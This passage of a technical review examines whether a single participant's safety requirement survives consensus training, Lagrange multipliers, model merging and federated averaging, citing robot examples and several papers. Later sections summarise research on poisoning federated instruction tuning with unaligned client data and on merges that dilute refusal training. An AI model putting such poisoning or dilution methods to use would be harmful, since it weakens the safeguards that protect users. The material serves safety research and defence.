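In each round the nine take a step towards 1, and averaging with the tenth removes only a tenth of their excess over 0.2. They settle where the two effects balance. The tenth robot's own copy stays at 0.2, but that protects the school only if none of the other nine drives past it. Larger fleets also do worse with a constant step. With a step size of 0.01, 99 fast robots settle at 0.60, while nine settle at 0.27.

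The steps therefore have to shrink towards zero, but not too quickly. If they halved every round, they would cover only a finite total distance, and the agents might stop before reaching the best model that everyone accepts. Nedić and colleagues require step sizes whose sum is infinite but whose squares have a finite sum, such as 1/k in round k. The robots' excess is then about 8/k, so it takes about 800 rounds to fall to 0.01.

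They prove convergence to the best acceptable model in two cases. In the first, all agents have the same limit. In the second, the limits differ, but every agent communicates with every other at equal weights, and the agents' sets of acceptable models are bounded and overlap in more than a boundary. The proof does not cover a single agent with an unusual limit at the edge of a sparse network. They leave the case of different limits and changing weights to future work.

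Projection also requires finding the nearest acceptable model. This is easy if the limit is on a maximum speed setting. But if the limit is on behaviour, such as how often a robot driven by a neural network comes too close to a pedestrian, finding the nearest acceptable weights is a hard training problem, and the theorem's convexity condition probably fails.

### A price that rises until the limit holds

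A multiplier avoids that problem, because the agent only has to measure how far the model breaks the limit. The tenth robot adds λ(θ − 0.2) to its loss, where λ is the multiplier, and after each round it sets

new λ = max(0, λ + ρ(θ − 0.2))

where ρ is a step size. If the agents average after every gradient step, the nine pull upwards with a total force of 9(1 − θ) and the tenth pulls downwards with λ. The fleet settles at 1 − λ/9, so the limit holds once λ reaches 7.2.

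With 99 fast robots, λ would have to reach 79.2. The tenth operator does not need to know this in advance, because λ keeps rising as long as the fleet drives too fast. A fixed penalty, like the steep loss in the previous section, does not adjust this way.

Many algorithms cap their multipliers to keep training stable or to make a proof work, but with a cap the fleet can exceed the limit again. If λ can't go above 5, the nine robots outweigh the penalty and the speed settles at 0.44. A multiplier also doesn't keep the model safe during training. If λ starts at zero, the fleet exceeds the limit until λ has risen enough, whereas a robot that projects keeps its own copy within the limit from the first round.

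### Private multipliers in a network

Lu, Zhang and colleagues, in *Decentralized Policy Gradient Descent Ascent for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, combine private multipliers with consensus steps. Their algorithm, Safe Dec-PG, is for agents that learn by trial and error in a shared environment. What they learn is a policy, a rule for choosing actions. Every agent sees the state of the environment and everyone's actions, but only its own rewards and safety scores. The team looks for a joint policy θ that maximises

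(R₁(θ) + … + Rₙ(θ)) / n, subject to S_i(θ) ≥ c_i for every agent i

where R_i is agent i's expected total reward, S_i is its expected total safety score, and c_i is the lowest score it accepts. Both totals give later steps less weight. Each agent keeps its own copy θ_i of the whole joint policy, and all the copies must end up equal. Agent i's private loss is

f_i = −R_i(θ_i) + λ_i(c_i − S_i(θ_i))

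Each round has four steps:

1. The agent averages its copy of the joint policy with its neighbours' copies, and moves against its current estimate of the team's mean gradient.
2. It tries out the policy several times and uses the results to estimate the gradient of f_i.
3. It averages its estimate of the team's gradient with its neighbours' estimates, then adds the change in its own gradient since the last round.
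4. It updates λ_i from its own safety score, without averaging it with anyone else's.

The third step, called gradient tracking, lets every agent follow the team's mean gradient without seeing the others' rewards. When one agent's private multiplier λ_i rises, its gradient changes, and tracking gradually spreads that change to everyone's estimate of the mean, so all agents' updates reflect how heavily that one agent weights its limit.

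The multiplier update differs slightly from the robots' version:

new λ_i = max(0, (1 − ργ)λ_i + ρ(c_i − S_i))

The extra γ shrinks the multiplier slightly in every round. Lu and colleagues need this shrinkage for their proof and reduce it in proportion to 1/√r, where r is the round. Until it disappears, it keeps the multiplier below the value needed to enforce the limit. If γ were exactly 1/√r, the ten robots would still be driving at about 0.27 after 10,000 rounds and at 0.207 after a million.

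Lu and colleagues prove that the algorithm approaches a stationary point, where no small change improves the outcome for the policy or the multipliers. The policy at that point may not be the best one, because the losses are not bowl-shaped. They define a gap as the sum of the size of the team's mean gradient, the disagreement between the agents' copies, and the mean distance of the multipliers from a resting point. After N rounds, the expected squared gap is at most proportional to log(N)/√N, plus an error that shrinks as agents try out each policy more often. Halving the gap therefore takes roughly 16 times as many rounds.

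For an agent with an unusual limit, this guarantee has two weak points. First, the multiplier part of the gap is a mean over the agents, so a team of ten could have a gap of 0.01 while one agent missed its limit by 0.1. Second, the proof assumes that the multipliers stay below a fixed bound and that some policy meets every limit with room to spare. If the robots' bound is 5, then at a speed of 0.44 the gradients cancel, the copies agree, and the multiplier is at its maximum and can't rise. The gap is zero, yet the fleet exceeds the limit by 0.24. A stationary point guarantees that the limit is met only if the bound is higher than the multiplier needed to enforce the limit.

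In the test, five simulated agents each tried to reach their own landmark without colliding with the others. They could move in four directions or stay still. An agent's reward rose as it approached its landmark, and a collision carried a penalty of 1. Lu and colleagues scaled the rewards differently for each agent to represent different priorities. The safety score rose with the distance between the closest agents. Safe Dec-PG earned a similar reward to a version of gradient tracking without safety limits, but its safety score, averaged over the network, was much higher.

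That is good evidence that private multipliers can work without a server, but weak evidence about a minority, because all five agents had the same minimum score, 0.8. A network average could also hide one agent's failure. If four agents scored 0.95 and one scored 0.2, the mean would still be 0.8. The setting is also easier than the robots' in one respect. A joint policy has separate parameters for each agent's behaviour, so one agent can drive slowly while the others drive fast. An agent's limit conflicts with the others' rewards only if it depends on what they do, as a minimum distance does.

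Liu, Yuan and colleagues argue in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Distributional Cost Critic and Maximum Entropy Optimization* that sharing parameters may lead Safe Dec-PG to a poor solution. Requiring agents to agree on a joint policy is less restrictive than making them all behave alike, but each agent must then store and exchange parameters for the whole team.

### One policy, with a different limit at each client

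*Federated Reinforcement Learning with Constraint Heterogeneity* (Jin, Zhang and Zhang, 2024) studies a case closer to the delivery robots. The clients train the same policy in separate copies of the same environment and share a single reward. Each client can observe only one of the limits, but the final policy must satisfy them all. One motivating example is a language model that users' devices fine-tune together, where devices serving different groups observe different fairness constraints.

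If one trainer knew every limit, it could combine the reward J(θ) with a price on each cost C_i(θ) that exceeds its limit d_i. Jin and colleagues split that combined objective into one part for each of the N clients:

L_i = J(θ)/N + λ_i(d_i − C_i(θ))

These local Lagrange functions add up to the central objective, and client i can compute L_i from what it observes. In each local step, it runs its own copy of the policy, changes the copy to increase L_i, and adjusts its multiplier λ_i according to the cost the copy incurred. After E local steps, the server averages the policies. The averaging leaves the multipliers unchanged, so each client starts the next round with its own λ_i.

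For one version of the method, FedNPG, they prove that both the lost reward and the total violation shrink at least as fast as a quantity proportional to

E · N / √T

where T is the total number of steps. Going from two clients to ten makes this bound five times as large, and it takes 25 times as many steps to bring it back down. Going from one local step to ten requires 100 times as many. Jin and colleagues point out that results for a single trainer who knows all the limits also get worse as the number of limits grows. Some error remains however long training lasts, because the policy may be unable to represent the best behaviour and the gradients come from limited samples.

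The guarantee applies in expectation to a policy that the algorithm picks at random from the whole training run, so the last policy could do worse. As in Safe Dec-PG, there must be some policy that meets every limit with a margin. Jin and colleagues show that the ideal multipliers sum to at most a constant divided by that margin, so the multipliers may have to grow very large if the margin is narrow.

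Jin and colleagues tested a neural-network version, FedPPO, on three standard control tasks with two limits each. In CartPole and Inverted-Pendulum, a cart must keep a pole upright, and each limit restricts how long the cart may spend in certain zones of the track. In Acrobot, the agent must swing a two-part arm up to a target height, and the limits restrict pushing and pulling while the first joint is within a certain range of angles. They compared FedPPO with agents that trained alone, each with access to one limit, and with an agent that had access to both.

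Every method reached the maximum reward in CartPole and Inverted-Pendulum, but only FedPPO and the all-knowing agent met both limits. Each agent that trained alone met the limit it knew and broke the other. In Acrobot, FedPPO met both limits with a reward comparable to the all-knowing agent's, while the agents trained alone clearly broke the limit they couldn't observe. In a grid world where wind pushed the agent towards hazards, FedNPG met all three limits and again earned a reward comparable to an all-knowing agent's.

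These results show that a limit known to only one client can survive parameter averaging. But in the three control tasks, each client knew one of two limits, so neither limit was known only to a minority. In CartPole and Inverted-Pendulum, meeting both limits also didn't reduce the reward. The tests didn't include the harder case, in which nine clients would gain from breaking the tenth's limit.

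### When the local copy passes and the shared model fails

In that harder case, it matters which policy the client uses to set its penalty weight for breaking the limit. In Jin and colleagues' algorithm, each client updates this weight, called a multiplier, using its local policy, which has already moved away from the average. The multiplier can then stop rising while the shared policy still breaks the limit.

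Suppose the ten robots take five local steps of size 0.01 between averages, and the tenth adjusts its multiplier slowly. Training settles at a shared speed of 0.32. In each round, the tenth robot measures its own copy's speed at 0.32, 0.26, 0.20, 0.14 and 0.08. These speeds average 0.20, which is its limit, so the increases and decreases in its multiplier cancel. The multiplier stays at 6 instead of rising to 7.2, the value needed to enforce the limit with one local step, and every new round starts with a model that drives at 0.32.

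The tenth robot could instead test the shared model at the start of each round and set its penalty from that result alone. The table compares the two rules at a step size of 0.01.

| Local steps | Shared speed, price set on the local copy | Shared speed, price set on the shared model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 0.31 |

Testing the shared model solves the problem for two local steps but hardly helps with five. With five, the penalty keeps rising without end, but the tenth robot can't submit a speed below zero. From a shared speed of 0.2, the other nine would together move up by 0.35, while the tenth could move down by at most 0.2, so no penalty can make up the difference (the local-step bias from the previous section). With steps of size 0.001, five local steps leave the speed at 0.214 under the first rule and at 0.20 under the second.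 A client with a hard limit therefore needs both a test of the shared model and small enough movements between averages.

This doesn't contradict Jin and colleagues' theorem, which applies when longer planned training runs use smaller steps, keeping the local copies close to the average. Their control tasks used fixed step sizes and at least ten local updates between averages. The effect is much weaker with only two clients. In the five-step example, a single fast robot and a single school robot would settle at 0.215 instead of 0.32.

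A client could also leave a safety margin. Jin and colleagues prove that the costs of two policies differ by at most a constant times the distance between their parameters. If the local policy's cost is below the limit by at least that amount, the averaged policy must also meet the limit. But the constant is large. It includes the number of possible actions and grows with the square of the planning horizon, so for long tasks the required margin could rule out every useful policy.

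### Private limits and shared budgets

Safe Dec-PG and the method of Jin and colleagues both leave the multipliers out of the average. Averaging the multipliers is the right choice for a different kind of limit. In *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus*, Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson (2026) consider agents that share one budget, such as buildings that draw power from the same grid. Only the total matters, so a building that uses less than an equal share leaves more for the others.

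Each building trains its policy in advance to respond to any value of the multiplier. During operation, it raises its multiplier when it uses more than an equal share of the budget and lowers it when it uses less, then averages the multiplier with its neighbours'. The buildings exchange no policy parameters. In the main simulation, the limit on total grid use was 27% of peak demand, and two buildings needed twice as much power as the rest. With averaging, the multipliers converged, total use stayed within the limit, and the buildings met their demand. Without averaging, total use also stayed within the limit, but only because buildings kept postponing their demand. The multipliers of the two high-demand buildings rose to their cap of 15 because each was trying to keep to an equal share, which the budget didn't require.

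Suppose the robots used this method for their speed limits. Nine have a limit of 1 and the tenth has a limit of 0.2. At any speed between these values, the nine lower the shared multiplier and the tenth raises it. The multiplier stops changing when the mean excess over the ten limits is zero, which happens at their mean, 0.92. The fleet then satisfies the pooled limit but exceeds the tenth robot's limit by 0.72, the same amount as when the robots averaged their finished models.

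Averaging undermines the one agent's limit because the other nine agents have unused room in theirs. If those nine had no limits at all, averaging would only slow the multiplier's rise, and the one agent's limit would eventually hold.

Amaya-Corredor and colleagues make the same distinction in their system. Each building must also meet all of its own demand in the long run, and the multiplier for that requirement stays private. In simulations with up to 1,000 agents, their method kept to the grid budget at a cost within 0.2% of a central controller's. They prove that the remaining violation of the shared budget shrinks with a better-connected network, more exchanges per update and smaller steps.

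They also tested whether the two multipliers could be fixed in advance, by training 414 policies, each with a different pair of values. Only seven kept to the grid limit without postponing more and more demand, so an operator who has to choose a penalty weight in advance could easily choose a bad one.

### Limits that allow no violations

A private limit on an average over time can still conceal failures. The safety scores in Safe Dec-PG and the costs in Jin and colleagues' method are expected totals, so careful driving at one moment can offset dangerous driving at another. *DePAint* (Hassan, Wadith and colleagues, 2023) therefore gives each agent two kinds of private limit: an average limit on the expected total and a peak limit that must hold at every step. In its example of delivery drones, energy use needs an average limit, while speed and altitude near a hospital need peak limits. The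 school robot's speed limit is also a peak limit.

Liu and colleagues make the related objection that a limit on expected cost can miss rare but severe violations. If a policy causes a cost of 100 in one run out of 100 and none in the others, its expected cost is 1, which is within a limit of 5. They instead limit the mean cost of the worst runs. For the worst 10% of runs, that mean is 10, so the same policy exceeds the limit.

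The strictest version is in *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2025), which requires every agent to stay out of its unsafe states at every time step. It checks this using the worst violation by any agent at any time, so nine safe agents can't compensate for an unsafe tenth.

Multipliers work badly with such a rule. The total violation is positive if any violation occurs and zero otherwise, so the multiplier can rise but never fall. Once it is large, each further violation produces a gradient large enough to destabilise training. Zhang and colleagues replace the multiplier with a cap z on the team's cost. For a given z, they train the policy to minimise either the worst violation or the amount by which the cost exceeds z, whichever is larger. The smallest z for which neither is positive gives the best safe policy.

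In the robot example, the objective is to minimize the sum of the nine fast robots' losses. If z is 2, the best compromise is a speed of 0.31, which breaks both the limit and the cap, so z has to rise. When z is 2.88, the best compromise is a speed of 0.2, which satisfies both. The number of fast robots affects how much meeting the limit adds to their total loss, but it does not weaken the limit.

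In simulations of eight tasks, Zhang and colleagues' method was as safe as the most cautious alternative and performed as well as the most aggressive one. It also completed two tasks with real quadcopters without a safety failure. After training, each agent can choose z using its own observations and messages from its neighbours. But training is centralized, so the tenth robot's operator would have to give the trainer a measure of when the limit is broken. Projected consensus and private multipliers keep that measure secret.

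## Does merging language models preserve one model's safety training?

Projection and multipliers work because training continues. When the shared model breaks a limit, the agent with that limit can correct it in the next round. Merging usually has no next round, so one model's safety training must survive a single averaging step.

### Why averaging weights is not averaging behaviour

Averaging ten speed settings gives a speed between the slowest and the fastest, but averaging language models' weights may not give behaviour between theirs, because a network multiplies weights together and passes the results through nonlinear functions. Suppose a tiny network has two weights and refuses a request if their product is at least 0.5. Networks with weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both refuse, because each product is 1. Averaging them gives a network with weights (0, 0) and a product of 0, which answers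 the request.

Merging works much better when the models share a starting point. If two copies of the tiny network start at (0.8, 0.8), and training moves one to (1, 1) and the other to (1.2, 0.9), their products are 1 and 1.08. The average, (1.1, 0.95), has a product of 1.045, very close to the mean of the two. Song and Zheng explain that a common start ties each internal unit to a role, so the same weight does a similar job in every copy. For two such models they give the bound

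loss of the average ≤ mean of the two losses + (L/8) · d²

where L is the highest curvature of the loss and d is the distance between the two sets of weights. Fine-tuning usually moves the weights only a short way, which keeps the last term small.

This bound limits scrambling but offers little protection against dilution. If one model has a safety loss of 0 and the other has a safety loss of 10, the averaged model may have a loss of 5 even when the last term is negligible. Whether a loss of 5 is acceptable depends on the safety requirement.

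Most merging methods work with task vectors. A task vector is a fine-tuned model's weights minus those of the model it started from.

- Linear averaging takes the weighted mean of the models. For two models with equal weights, the result is the starting model plus half of each task vector.
- Task arithmetic adds the task vectors to the starting model, each multiplied by a factor that the developer chooses. The factors need not add up to one.
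- SLERP, or spherical linear interpolation, moves from one model to the other along an arc instead of a straight line.
- TIES drops the smallest changes in each task vector. For each weight, it then compares the total of the positive changes with the total of the negative ones, and averages only the changes on the larger side.
- DARE drops changes at random and scales up the rest to compensate. Developers often combine it with TIES, as DARE-TIES.

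### Refusal survives and grading does not

The clearest test of two safety behaviours in one merge is *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026). The researchers fine-tuned two copies of Gemma-3-1B-IT, a small open model from Google. They trained one on the CARES dataset to grade medical prompts on a four-level scale of harm, and the other on WildJailbreak, a large collection of adversarial prompts, to refuse harmful requests. They used the same learning rate, batch size and number of passes over the data for both, then merged the two models by four methods, giving each model equal weight.

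| Model | Harm graded correctly (%) | Attacks refused (%) | Harmless requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.3 | 28.7 | 92.9 |
| Grading model | 77.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| Refusal model | 0.8 | 88.0 | 73.8 |
| Linear merge | 12.7 | 81.1 | 81.0 |
| SLERP merge | 12.9 | 81.2 | 80.5 |
| TIES merge | 0.6 | 82.2 | 74.3 |
| DARE-TIES merge | 0.8 | 85.3 | 72.9 |

The merged models kept nearly all of the refusal behaviour but lost nearly all of the grading ability. If merging averaged behaviour, they would have refused about 44% of attacks and graded about 39% of prompts correctly. Even the best merge graded less accurately than random guessing among the four levels, which would be right about 25% of the time.

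The two task vectors were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0.011, where 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite one. In every layer, the refusal vector was four to five times as long as the grading vector. The refusal vector's length ranged from 0.84 to 1.41 across layers, and the grading vector's from 0.20 to 0.35.

Equal-weight averaging halves both vectors, but it may not affect the two models equally. If the grading vector has a length of 1 and the refusal vector a length of 4.5, the merged model keeps half of the grading update but is also shifted sideways by 2.25, more than twice the length of the full grading update. Relative to the refusal update, the sideways shift is only 0.5, about a ninth of that update's full length. A nonlinear network may well tolerate the smaller shift but not the larger one.

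TIES and DARE-TIES favour the long vector more directly, because they compare the sizes of changes. Where a weight had risen in one model and fallen in the other, the refusal model's change prevailed 73.5% of the time. SLERP made almost no difference, because the models' weights still pointed in nearly the same direction as the starting model's, so the arc it followed was nearly a straight line.

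Choudhary and colleagues also looked for the attention heads that each behaviour needs. Attention heads carry information from one part of a text to another, and the model has 104 of them. Grading needed 76 and refusal 63, with 46 in common. After linear averaging, the merged model still needed 82% of the heads that only refusal had needed, but 43% of those that only grading had needed. Every merged model still relied on about half or more of the grading model's heads, yet could hardly grade at all, so a developer who checked only that the right heads were still in use would have missed the failure.

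The refusal model had trained on about 29 times as many examples as the grading model, so Choudhary and colleagues repeated the experiment with about 9,000 examples for each. That made very large weight changes in the refusal model about 40 times rarer. Grading accuracy still did not recover, and the share of attacks refused fell. Linear averaging and SLERP each gave 10.5% grading accuracy and 58.8% refusal, while TIES gave 0.4% and 69.2%. DARE-TIES now favored grading over refusal, with 20% of prompts graded correctly and only 29.2% of attacks refused, about the same refusal rate as the starting model.

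Choudhary and colleagues take this as evidence that size decides which behaviour survives. The DARE-TIES result fits that view well, but the linear result less so. A smaller gap should have helped grading, but its accuracy fell slightly, from 12.7% to 10.5%. Perhaps grading needs its full update and fails at half strength whatever it is merged with. Averaging the grading model with the unchanged starting model would help distinguish these explanations.

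They acknowledge that they tested only one small model and one pair of behaviours, always at equal weights. They also note that the refusal model trained on less data was weaker on its own, at 77% instead of 88%, so the size of its update and the strength of its refusal fell together. They suggest separating these factors by scaling both task vectors to the same length before merging.

Equal merging weights did not give the two models equal influence. With TIES, one large change can outweigh many small ones. Suppose nine models each raise a parameter by 0.001, a tenth lowers it by 0.010, and all ten changes survive the first step. The decrease is larger than the combined increases, so TIES lowers the parameter by the full 0.010, whereas a plain mean would lower it by only 0.0001. A safety team whose training changes the parameters a lot could therefore prevail over nine others, while a team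 with a subtle requirement, such as grading harm correctly, could lose even if it trained half of the models.

### One safe model among less safe ones

Both models in that experiment had some kind of safety training, but the more common worry is a merge in which only some models do. An early paper on this problem, *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues, 2024), showed that merging a misaligned model with aligned ones can compromise the safety of the result.

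In *LED-Merging*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested the reverse case, in which the safety-trained model is in the minority. They merged Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meta's safety-trained model, with a mathematics model and a programming model from the same family. On the HarmBench test, the safety-trained model gave harmful responses to 21.5% of requests, the mathematics model to 42% and the programming model to 61.25%. The table gives the rates for the merged models. Of the merging methods, Model Stock estimates a central point among the models, and Breadcrumbs discards the largest and smallest changes.

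| Merging method | Safe + mathematics (%) | Safe + programming (%) | All three (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Stock | 36.0 | 17.25 | 23.25 |
| Breadcrumbs | 33.0 | 39.5 | 38.25 |
| Task arithmetic | 26.5 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| TIES | 35.75 | 45.0 | 41.25 |
| LED-Merging | 21.0 | 14.75 | 20.75 |

With the four existing methods, 11 of the 12 merges were less safe than the safety-trained model, but all 12 were safer than the least safe model in the mix. Merging therefore diluted the safety training. In the last column, where the safety-trained model was one of three, it lost some of its effect, but far from all of it. The loss ranged from under two percentage points to almost twenty, depending on the method. These figures may overstate how well merging preserves safety, because Ma and colleagues searched for the best settings for each method.

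LED-Merging, the paper's own method, is designed to keep the models from overwriting one another's changes. It uses example data and gradients to score how much each weight matters to a task. It keeps changes to weights that score highly in both the starting model and the fine-tuned one, but drops changes to weights that matter to more than one task. The merged models ranged from slightly to clearly safer than the safety-trained model.

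The mathematics results complicate this success. On GSM8K, a test of school-level word problems, the safety-trained model scored 81% and the mathematics model 79%. Every merge of the two with a usable score fell below 60%, and LED-Merging scored just under 50%. Merging seems to have damaged an ability that both models had, rather than letting one model override the other. The same process could damage a safety behaviour that every participant shares.

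Something similar may have happened with Mistral-7B. On HarmBench, the safety-trained version gave harmful responses to 54.75% of requests, more than the mathematics version's 46%. Merges made with task arithmetic, TIES and Breadcrumbs were worse than both, at 55.75% to 63.75%. LED-Merging brought the rate down to 16%.

### How little it takes

When a model is merged with several specialists, it is hard to tell how large a share of other models' weights can be mixed in before its safety training weakens. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, varied that share directly. They mixed the instruction-tuned version of a model, which has had safety training, with its pre-trained version, which has not, in steps of 10%. They wanted to reduce overconfidence, which instruction tuning makes worse, but they also tested the mixtures on ToxiGen, a toxic-language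 test in which a higher score is safer.

| Share of the instruction-tuned model | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 86.4 | 82.8 |
| 90% | 58.2 | 58.1 |
| 70% | 54.6 | 58.3 |
| 50% | 43.3 | 58.5 |
| 0% | 43.2 | 60.3 |

Giving the pre-trained model a 10% share in the average removed about two-thirds of Gemma's safety advantage and all of Qwen's. Every Qwen mixture scored slightly below both of the models it came from. These losses came from a one-off average with a model that lacked safety training but had not been trained to be unsafe.

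Other abilities barely changed at the same mixture. Gemma's accuracy at following precise instructions was 77.1% before mixing and 76.2% when pre-trained weights made up a tenth of the mixture. Its score on hard mathematics problems fell from 55.8% to 55.1%. A developer who checked only general abilities would have seen almost no loss, and better calibration.

ToxiGen is a single test, and Gemma's score is nearly constant at 43 for every mixture up to a half, which suggests that the test cannot detect further harm below that point. Scores on WMDP, which measures hazardous knowledge, changed little in either family, staying between 56% and 59% for Gemma and between 58% and 63% for Qwen. This would be expected if the knowledge comes from pre-training and safety training mainly changes how the model uses it.

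Hu and colleagues argue that mixing adds no new risk, since anyone can already download the pre-trained model and no mixture is less safe than that model. But in their results, some Qwen mixtures do worse than the pre-trained model on both tests, by less than three points. Matching the pre-trained model's safety also would not help an agent whose requirement that model fails.

Exaggerating a language-model agent's update is not a good way to compensate for averaging. When Hu and colleagues extended the instruction-tuning update beyond its full length, accuracy at following instructions fell from 75.4% at 1.1 times the update to 10.3% at twice the update. An agent that exaggerates its update is in much the same position as the school robot that would have had to submit a negative speed, because a model with weights far outside the normal range may not work at all.

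### Putting safety back deliberately

A much more encouraging result comes from merges in which someone knows which model carries the safety training and designs the merge around it. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, started from the observation that fine-tuning on harmless data can erode a model's refusals. They fine-tuned four safety-trained models on mathematics or medical questions, using small added sets of parameters called adapters and leaving the original weights fixed. They also trained one adapter per model on at most 2,500 safety examples. The repair then has three steps:

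1. For each layer, take the difference between the safety-trained and the unaligned version of the model as the direction of safety.
2. Measure how closely the layer's fine-tuning change follows that direction.
3. If the match falls below a threshold, replace the change with a weighted mean of itself and the safety adapter's change. Otherwise leave the layer alone.

After fine-tuning on mathematics, the share of harmful responses on a test called DirectHarm changed as follows.

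| Model | Before fine-tuning (%) | After fine-tuning (%) | After SafeMERGE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.0 | 27.8 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.3 | 28.3 | 8.8 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 18.2 | 25.3 | 8.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 14.2 | 22.1 | 10.1 |

Mathematics accuracy dropped by less than half a point for Llama-2 and rose slightly for the others. Results were best when the safety adapter supplied only 10 to 40% of the mean, and merging as few as eight layers helped considerably.

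A share of 10% to 40% is enough in SafeMERGE, while 90% was not enough for Hu and colleagues, because the percentages refer to different things. SafeMERGE takes a weighted mean of only the adapters, and both adapters sit on top of a fixed model that already has safety training. Hu and colleagues averaged all the weights, so each step moved the whole model towards one with no safety training. An agent in the minority is therefore much better placed if the common starting model already meets its requirement and the others have only drifted from it.

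The direction of a layer's weight change was a better indicator of damage than its size. When Djuhera and colleagues chose layers by how far the weights had moved, Llama-3.1's accuracy in mathematics fell from 78.2% to 42.1%, and 17.4% of its responses were still harmful. Large changes often reflected what the model had learned about mathematics. This result is compatible with Choudhary and colleagues' finding, because the size of an update affects how much it disturbs the others in a merge but is a poor indicator of whether it is harmful.

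Simpler repairs also help. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) reports that merging a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning reduces the loss of safety without new safety data. In Djuhera and colleagues' comparison, a version of this approach cut Llama-3.1's harmful responses from 28.3% to 13.5%. It worked less well for Qwen-2.5, where harmful responses fell only from 22.1% to 17.7% and mathematics accuracy dropped from 77% to 65.7%. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2025) found that mixing the task vectors of medical and financial models with one from safety training made the models substantially safer, with little or no loss of skill.

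None of these methods asks how strongly each model's owner would object to a change, which is the information that the robots lost when they averaged finished models. Song and Zheng describe one that does, called Fisher-weighted merging. For each weight j, the merged value is

θ_j = (F₁ⱼθ₁ⱼ + F₂ⱼθ₂ⱼ + …) / (F₁ⱼ + F₂ⱼ + …)

where θ_ij is the value in model i and F_ij is the Fisher information, which estimates how sharply model i's predictions change when that weight moves. For the robots, suppose that F equals the curvature. The nine have a curvature of 1 and a speed of 1, and the tenth has a curvature of 91 and a speed of 0. The merged speed is 9/100 = 0.09, exactly the setting that a central trainer would choose, where the plain mean of the finished models was 0.90. A merge can thus respect a strong objection without any further training.

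The calculation is less exact for a language model because the full version would track every pair of weights, which is impossible with billions of them. Developers instead treat each weight separately and ignore the connections between weights. Song and Zheng report that even this simpler version consistently beats plain averaging across many combinations of tasks. But it still weighs preferences against each other, so a hard limit can fail just as it can under central training.

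Another proposal is meant to stop large updates from drowning out small but important ones. *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) merges models trained separately for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. It reports gains of 1 to 3% over earlier merging methods and 2 to 5% over training one model on mixed data. In each layer, the method weights a model by its share of the unusually large changes. But if one model's changes are all 4.5 times as large as another's, this formula gives it 4.5 times the weight, so the ratio between their contributions grows from 4.5 to about 20. The method may reduce noise, but it would not obviously have rescued the grading model.

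### When the averaging repeats

Federated instruction tuning applies federated averaging to a language model that clients fine-tune on their own conversations, so training and averaging repeat over many rounds, unlike in a one-time merge. *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (Ye, Chai and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when some clients train on unaligned data, which teaches a model to comply with harmful requests. Ten clients held 500 examples each, and three of them had unaligned data. In each of 100 rounds, the server picked three clients, which each took ten local training steps and sent back their adapters for averaging.

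With a public set of chatbot conversations as the ordinary training data, a judging model rated 66% of the final model's answers to harmful requests as safe when no client had unaligned data. When three of the ten clients had unaligned data, the figure fell to 26% or 11%, depending on which unaligned data they had. With a different set of ordinary conversations, it fell from 43% to 12% or 6%. The drop was about as large with 50 or 100 clients when 30% of them had unaligned data. Helpfulness scores hardly changed, so ordinary quality checks would not have revealed the problem.

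Seven clients failed to outweigh the three unaligned ones. If safety had fallen in proportion to the share of unaligned clients, the first figure would have dropped only from 66% to about 46%. One likely reason is that the seven trained mostly on ordinary conversations, which teach a model little about harmful requests, while the other three trained almost entirely on such requests and so supplied most of the training on them. Random selection also contributes, because each round draws three of the ten clients, and the unaligned ones form a majority in about 18% of rounds.

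Unaligned data can come from ordinary users as well as attackers. *FedDetox* (2026) describes "unintended data poisoning", in which people's unfiltered messages, such as angry emails, enter the training data and weaken the shared model's refusals. A client that cares about safety may then be training alongside many others who mean no harm but whose data makes the shared model less safe.

By the same reasoning, a safety-minded minority could benefit when the other participants have no data on the question. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), a study of attacks, found that a minority of clients trained to refuse a particular topic can make the whole federated model refuse it, and that the effect grows with their share. This agrees with the earlier calculation that indifferent participants delay the adoption of a requirement under repeated averaging but don't prevent it.

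That evidence is indirect because those clients were attacking the system, not protecting a safety requirement of their own. None of these experiments trained one client on safety and the others only on ordinary tasks, then tracked the first client's safety requirement over the rounds. Such a test would need to keep the total amount of safety data the same in every run, to separate the effect of the number of safety-trained clients from the effect of the amount of safety data.

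Ye and colleagues repaired the model's safety by having the server fine-tune it after the last average, for 500 steps on 1,000 examples of refusals of harmful requests and helpful answers to normal ones. In the case where safety had fallen from 66% to 26%, the best version of this repair raised it to 84% with no loss of helpfulness. Existing filters for suspicious updates did not raise the rate by more than about six points in any test. A later section explains why such filters have trouble and whom else they may exclude.

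The repair works because the server adds its own safety objective after averaging. The clients don't need to cooperate, but the repair covers only what that objective defines as harmful. If a hospital needs the shared model to grade medical risk and the server's examples teach it only to refuse, the repaired model could score very well on the server's test and still fail the hospital's.

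## Do minority participants lose out in federated learning?

A shared model can work less well for some clients, typically those with little data or with data unlike everyone else's. *Federated Learning for Generalization, Robustness, Fairness* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2023) calls this a problem of performance fairness. Most experiments measure accuracy, and some measure group fairness, meaning whether a model treats demographic groups, such as men and women, alike. Very few set a requirement for each client in advance and count how many of those requirements the model meets.

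### Accuracy under FedAvg

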